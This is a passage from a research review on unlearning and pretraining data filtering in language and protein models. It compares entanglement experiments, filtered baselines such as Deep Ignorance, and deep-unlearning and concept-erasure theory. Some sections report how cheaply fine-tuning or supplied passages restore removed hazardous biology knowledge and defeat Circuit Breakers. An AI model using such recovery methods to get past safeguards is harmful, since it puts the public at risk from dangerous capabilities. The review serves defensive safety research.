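They tested whether the forgotten details came back by fine-tuning each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompting it repeatedly for those details. The oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. These exceptions suggest that the link Boglioni and colleagues draw between precision and real erasure is weak, at least under an attack they describe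 as straightforward.

When the forget and retain sets asked for details in the same format, stronger settings made AlphaEdit forget both about equally, because the two kinds of question produced overlapping activations. Some methods had so much trouble with this that the main experiments always used different kinds of detail for the two sets, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Although the planted facts had separate weights, an edit to one set could still spread to the other.

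### Why Mechanistic Unlearning found a benefit

Guo and colleagues report a clear advantage for editing the lookup layers. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to change the sports associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They compared edits to the lookup layers, to weights chosen by causal tracing and to randomly chosen weights, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. After edits to the lookup layers, the models also gave the new answer in multiple-choice questions, over 40% more often than after edits located in other ways. When the researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, accuracy on the other half recovered by about 20% with lookup edits and by as much as 63% with causal tracing. Using probes, they found the original sport almost intact in the early layers of the models edited with causal tracing.

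This is compatible with the negative results, partly because the experiments compared different things. Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of vectors drawn from the whole model, so each set included vectors from both the lookup stage and later stages. Guo and colleagues compared one stage with another. The stage an edit changes may matter a good deal, even if the choice of vectors within that stage matters little.

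The two studies also measured different outcomes. Changing the question format and retraining on half the facts can both expose knowledge that an edit has only hidden, whereas the trade-off curves in the other study can't. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that location matters for removal. In two open models, the researchers found vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly damaging them removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks that try to extract it.

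Both studies tested methods that choose parts of the model by their effect on the output, and their results agree. Guo and colleagues found that this often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. In the other study, WAGLE and MemFlex, which choose weights by their effect on an output loss, were among the methods that failed to beat a random choice.

The positive result is fairly narrow because relearning distinguished the methods on only one task. In another task, Guo and colleagues changed the model's answer to golf for every athlete in one sport, and the choice of layers made little difference. Relearning was uninformative there because a model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can apply the same answer to the rest. On CounterFact, whose facts are more varied, relearning did not restore the old answers, whichever parts of the model the researchers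 had edited. It is also unclear how to find a lookup stage for a broad subject such as virology, which combines facts, procedures and reasoning.

### Overlap in the training text

Knowing where knowledge is located isn't enough to know what else depends on the same weights, which is the question of overlap. Until 2026, the evidence on overlap was mostly indirect, and some of it came from changing the algorithm. For example, CIR does less damage when it removes shared directions from the update, but this change may reduce damage for reasons other than overlap.

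Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared different forget sets and found that those more entangled with the retain set were harder to unlearn, as were those the model had memorised more strongly. However, they studied the removal of training examples rather than knowledge. The forget sets also contained different examples, some of which may have been harder to remove for reasons unrelated to overlap.

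Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided part of this problem by keeping the facts the same and changing only the training texts that stated them. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion weights on facts about invented people. In one version, each text stated a single fact. In another, a paragraph might combine a man's birthplace, job and relatives, and they tried to remove only one or a few of each paragraph's facts.

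They scored the whole trade-off curve, as Lee and colleagues had done. A score of 0.5 means that target and retained facts disappear at the same rate. With one fact per text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. With mixed paragraphs, they were close to 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons, so gradient ascent and task arithmetic barely separated the target facts from the retained ones. Removing all the facts in a paragraph together worked better, as did giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph.

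Unlearning was harder when the training data contained the target facts in three different wordings, and easier when it contained the retained facts that way. When all facts had three wordings, the overall trade-off improved. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way.

These experiments are close to a direct test because they change the model while keeping the facts and the unlearning algorithm fixed. But Wu and colleagues did not establish what the different texts had changed inside the model. They suspect that facts learned from the same passage become attached to the same representation of a person's name, but they leave the mechanism for later work. They also studied only knowledge added by fine-tuning.

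### Six models with graded entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six models to vary entanglement. All six have 254 million weights and were trained on the same English Wikipedia articles, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. They differ in how long they trained with SGTM, the gradient masking that steers biology into a few designated weights. One model never used it, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. The researchers used SGTM only to make biology more distinct from other subjects inside the model. They did not delete the designated weights afterwards or give the unlearning algorithms any information about them.

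To check that it had, they ran texts from two subject groups through each model, averaged the final layer's activations over each text, and scaled the result to length 1. Each text became a point, and each group a cloud of points. Three measures compared the clouds:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between the clouds. A lower score means less entanglement.
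- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where differences in the shape of the clouds also shift their averages, and measures the distance between the averages. Higher means less entanglement.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and averages how far the points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other. Again, higher means less entanglement.

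All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM training increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall more into two clusters than along an even scale. Wybitul and colleagues also compared the adjacent articles, such as those on medicine, with the general ones. The separation between these two groups grew too, by a quarter to a third as much as the separation between biology and the general articles. It should have stayed constant, because SGTM treated the two groups alike. It probably grew because the adjacent articles contain some unlabelled biology.

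Every model then went through three kinds of unlearning. Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology and lowers it on retained text, concentrating on tokens that the model predicts confidently. RMU scrambles the activations of biology texts. The third method, weight divergence regularisation, minimises

loss on retain set − λ × distance from the original weights

The method uses no biology text. It moves the weights as far from their starting point as it can while preserving performance on the retain set, so the model is likely to lose whatever the retain set doesn't protect.

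Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings per method, ran each five times, and kept the best trade-offs. They compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that perplexity had grown by about half. The table shows how much larger the rise in error on other text was for the ordinary model than for the least entangled ones:

| Method | Retained knowledge | Adjacent knowledge |
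|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times | same order, small differences |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the trade-off curves fall into the same two clusters as the entanglement measures. With RMU, the model with only 20% SGTM training did about as well as the least entangled models, a result the entanglement measures don't predict. RMU also damaged retained text only about a hundredth as much as weight divergence did, so a factor of four is a small absolute difference. With weight divergence, the averages are in the expected order but the error ranges overlap, so this method adds little evidence by itself.

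The adjacent results matter most to a developer who wants to keep medical knowledge, because none of the methods trained on adjacent text. Gradient ascent preserved knowledge of that text much better in the less entangled models. How far such a result applies elsewhere depends on the data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the adjacent texts in one benchmark of books shared more of their important weights with ordinary English than with the target texts. Preserving knowledge of those texts is therefore easier than preserving knowledge adjacent to hazardous biology.

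### What the six models cannot exclude

The texts and algorithms were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference between the models. But SGTM changes more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. The most problematic other change is in where knowledge is stored, because the least entangled models are probably also those in which biology is most localized. The algorithms weren't given the location of these weights, but gradients could still have directed their updates there. The experiments by Lee and colleagues make location a less likely explanation, though they placed knowledge in weights already used for other things, whereas SGTM's designated weights are largely reserved for biology.

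The less entangled models may also have had less biology knowledge to begin with. The SGTM model that Shilov and colleagues trained with the same architecture and masking settings was weak in biology before they deleted any weights. Wybitul and colleagues measure the rise in each model's error to allow for different starting points, but a rise of 0.4 may be easier to produce in a model that is already weak in biology. In the models that switched to SGTM partway through training, labelled biology articles had not updated most of the weights since the switch, so the biology knowledge in those weights may have faded. Matching the models by their biology knowledge before removal would help to settle this.

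The experiment used only one model at each level of SGTM training. The five runs per setting repeated only the unlearning, so the error ranges don't include chance differences between the pretrained models. Such a difference could explain the odd result for RMU at 20%. Because the six models fall into two clusters, the experiment is better evidence of a contrast between more and less entangled models than of a smooth relationship.

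The measures of entanglement are also fairly coarse because they only record whether texts on two subjects end up in different regions of the final layer. Two subjects could be well separated there and still depend on the same weights or processing steps earlier in the model.

Finally, the experiment measured forgetting by prediction error and did not test relearning, so part of the advantage could be that knowledge is easier to suppress in a less entangled model. The models are also about one-thirtieth the size of those Lee and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family store facts with less overlap, so an ordinary large model may start out less entangled than the small one here, and separating its knowledge further could help less.

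## Knowledge that both the target and the rest depend on

REX lowered accuracy on harmless biology and health questions by about 20 points. The edit may have been crude, or it may be that no edit could have preserved those answers. A model that never trained on the target texts can help distinguish these explanations. If it answers medical questions well but hazardous biology questions poorly, then weights can hold the medical knowledge without the hazardous knowledge, and an edit that produces a worse combination is not the best possible. If it also answers medical questions poorly, a crude edit can't be the cause because the model was never edited, but the filter may have removed too much of the training data.

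The filtered baselines for SGTM and GRAM served this purpose, mostly in small models. Three other studies examine filtering in its own right. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models without texts related to biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine and tried to keep biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, removed viruses from the training data of models that predict hidden amino acids in a protein.

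| Study | Weights | Target | Removed from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | 8.4% of documents in the main stage, 5% or 9% in the final stage |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Medical documents, or only the medical tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | 0.11% to 4.8% of protein sequences |

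O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage of training, but in the final stage it kept such documents if a classifier labeled them harmless. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label single tokens, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page. Maiwald and colleagues used a database of species to sort proteins. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, and their broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them.

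### What went missing along with the target

Removing viruses did almost no measurable harm to the protein models' other knowledge. At every model size, the average prediction error on non-viral proteins, measured in nats, stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. On viral proteins, the broadest filter raised the 650-million-weight model's error by 0.161 nats. However, Maiwald and colleagues measured the harm on a random sample of non-viral proteins. Judging by the size of the filters, only about 4% of such proteins closely resemble viral ones, so a loss on those could go unnoticed in the average.

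O'Brien and colleagues also found no net loss of general knowledge, but they limit that claim to subjects outside biology. Rathi and Radford tested adjacent knowledge more directly. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not lower scores on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million weights, at many levels of strictness. At the same error on medical text, models trained with token filtering had a lower error on biology papers. So document filtering removed some biology only because it was in the same documents as medical text. Measuring what a filtered model loses therefore overestimates how much adjacent knowledge has to be removed, and a finer filter may lower the estimate further. Rathi and Radford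 still call filtering a blunt instrument, because their classifier finds tokens that are about medicine, which aren't always the tokens that teach a model medicine.

### What survived without the target texts

The target knowledge also depends on the rest, so a model can learn some of it from the data left after filtering. The clearest measurement comes from the protein study, which in one test compared models' rankings of mutations by their effect with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. About 36% of the improvement on viruses therefore came from other proteins, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%).

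In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. A plausible reason is that stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins, which filtering out viruses cannot remove.

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and this closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, may be a similar case. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) notes that the models were initially poor at predicting mutations in those viruses. According to Scale, an AI company that took part in that research, common techniques can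 still recover harmful knowledge from such a model's hidden layers.

The averages also combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in error across the viral families with enough test sequences. For the family that includes influenza, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation on mutations by only 0.018. This drop may have been small because the unfiltered model was already weak there, as filtering tended to do the most damage where the unfiltered model had been strongest.

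Filtering removed facts from language models but not the ability to use them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to complete the answer without seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well on these. Reading a paper about a pathogen takes the same skills as reading one about a vaccine, so a developer can't remove those skills and keep a useful model. Adding Circuit Breakers, which disrupt activations on dangerous subjects, stopped the filtered models from using the supplied passages. No defense the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

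O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text with mixed results, and a tendency to be rude doesn't depend on knowing particular facts.

### How quickly filtered knowledge returns

Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that some tests teach a model the target again. Filtered models provide a baseline, because an edited model that recovers the target much faster than a filtered model learns it probably still contained the target before the test.

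By this measure, the edits look shallow. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the *Deep Ignorance* models' scores unchanged. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as durable as RMU, so filtering's advantage depends heavily on how much the filter catches.

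Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest protein model's lost performance for less than $80 of computing, and they estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous texts would be harder to collect. Viral protein sequences, however, are mostly public. How easily filtering can be reversed matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

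As model size increased, recovery took a growing share of the original training tokens in the protein models but a shrinking share in Rathi and Radford's language models. This may be because the protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while the larger language models trained on more. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

### Facts that follow from other facts

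Filtering and editing run into the same difficulty when the target follows from facts that are meant to stay. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with an invented family. In a slightly extended version of their example, a model knows four facts:

1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (the target).
2. Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores.
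3. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
4. Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

Anyone who extracts fact 2 can reverse it to get fact 1, the target. Facts 3 and 4 together also imply the target if a man's wife is the mother of his children, as the paper's rules assume. An edit therefore has to remove fact 2 and either fact 3 or fact 4 as well as the target. The request to forget fact 1 doesn't specify whether to remove the marriage or the identity of Wyatt's father, so somebody has to choose.

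Wu and colleagues call an edit deep if the target no longer follows from the remaining facts. They look for minimal sets of facts to remove, meaning sets in which every fact has to be removed for the edit to be deep. In this example, the minimal sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Recall is the share of a minimal set that a method removed, measured on the set it came closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the method kept. A method that removed only facts 1 and 2 would have 100% accuracy but 67% recall.

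They invented a world of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, because real databases had too many gaps. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on these facts, then used four methods to try to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. On average, no method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy, the share of other facts kept. When recall was at least 80%, the best accuracy was 77%, from gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model. This means that removing one fact erased roughly 160 others. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

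Removing the target alone was easy, and gradient ascent did it with little loss. But the methods trained only on the target, without the list of facts that imply it, so their low scores don't show that a minimal set is hard to remove once someone has found it. Regardless of the scores, a model that keeps facts 3 and 4 and can still reason has what it needs to reconstruct fact 1.

Nobody has a set of rules for deriving the conclusions of hazardous biology. They follow from facts, procedures and judgement, so a developer can't compute which harmless facts they would also have to remove.

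### What perfect erasure costs

Two pieces of knowledge can also be related more loosely, so that one is a clue to the other but doesn't determine it. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) work out how much other information is lost when one concept is completely removed from a set of representations, which are vectors such as those a model computes for words or comments. The concept might be the gender or religion that the words or comments refer to.

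Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z = f(X) the version after erasure. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain X is, and H(X|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The mutual information I(Z;A) is the number of bits that Z reveals about A, so perfect erasure means I(Z;A) = 0. Since f has access only to X, Z can reveal nothing about A beyond what X does, and therefore

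I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

The erased version of a representation X can keep at most the information in X that has nothing to do with the concept A. The proof assumes finitely many representations and concept values, with more representations than values. It also assumes that each representation occurs with only one value of the concept, so A can always be determined from X.

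Suppose X is equally likely to be any of four vectors, x₁ and x₂ for one value of the concept A and x₃ and x₄ for the other. X carries 2 bits, one of which is A. If f merges x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, it removes A and keeps the other bit, which is the most that the bound permits. This is possible because both groups have the same pattern of probabilities. When the patterns differ, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information.

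The bound concerns total information, but the same steps apply to a second concept B that should be kept:

I(Z;B) ≤ H(B|A) = H(B) − I(A;B)

If X originally determined B, erasing A loses at least I(A;B) bits of information about B, and can lose more. The loss is zero only if A and B are independent. For example, suppose 80 of 100 hazardous texts are medical, and 20 of 100 harmless texts are. To hide which texts are hazardous, f has to merge each hazardous text with a harmless one. It can form 20 pairs in which both texts are medical and 20 in which neither is. The remaining 60 hazardous medical texts have to merge with 60 harmless non-medical ones, and for those 120 texts the output no longer shows whether the text was medical. Under the bound, up to 0.72 of the original 1 bit about medicine could remain, but even the best merging keeps only 0.4.

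In tests on artificial data, the paper's method reached the theoretical limit when the groups had matching distributions. Older methods based on linear projection kept more information but left the concept readable. On real text embeddings, where Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions, their method hid religion better than competing methods and kept about as much other information as earlier non-linear methods.

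### From representations to weights

This theorem doesn't prove that removing virology from a model must damage its knowledge of medicine, because perfect concept erasure would hide even the fact that a text is about viruses, and unlearning doesn't require that. Rathi and Radford's filtered models couldn't answer medical questions, but linear probes trained on them could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as probes trained on an ordinary model.

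The inequality applies to any random quantities, so Z could stand for a model's weights, A for the target facts and B for the retained ones. The invented family is the extreme case, in which the retained facts imply the target. Weights with no information about the target must then lack at least as much information about the retained facts as the target contains. Calculating this loss for biology, however, would require knowing the probability of every alternative set of biological facts, which no one knows.

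Zero information is also a stricter standard than most developers need, because mutual information includes anything an attacker with unlimited time could extract. A developer may be content if extracting the knowledge from the weights is no easier than learning it elsewhere.

### Where to draw the line

Imperfect separation can still be useful. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that every bit kept beyond H(X|A) reveals at least one bit about the erased concept, so accepting a small leak recovers at most an equally small amount of the lost information.

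Results from the protein models suggest that a narrow filter can achieve much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters also had little effect on the error for viral families they left in the data, so a developer worried about human diseases could keep the data on viruses that infect bacteria. Rathi and Radford would also keep a complete model, as SGTM and GRAM allow, so that trusted users still have access to the shared knowledge.

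Either way, somebody has to decide whether to remove or keep the shared knowledge. The species database gave Maiwald and colleagues an unusually clean boundary, but the largest loss was on retroviruses, and scientists working on HIV drugs need the predictions that the filter removed. There is no such database for text. One of the six WMDP categories that define the target in *Deep Ignorance* is research on viral vectors. These modified viruses deliver genes to cells, and doctors use them in gene therapy.
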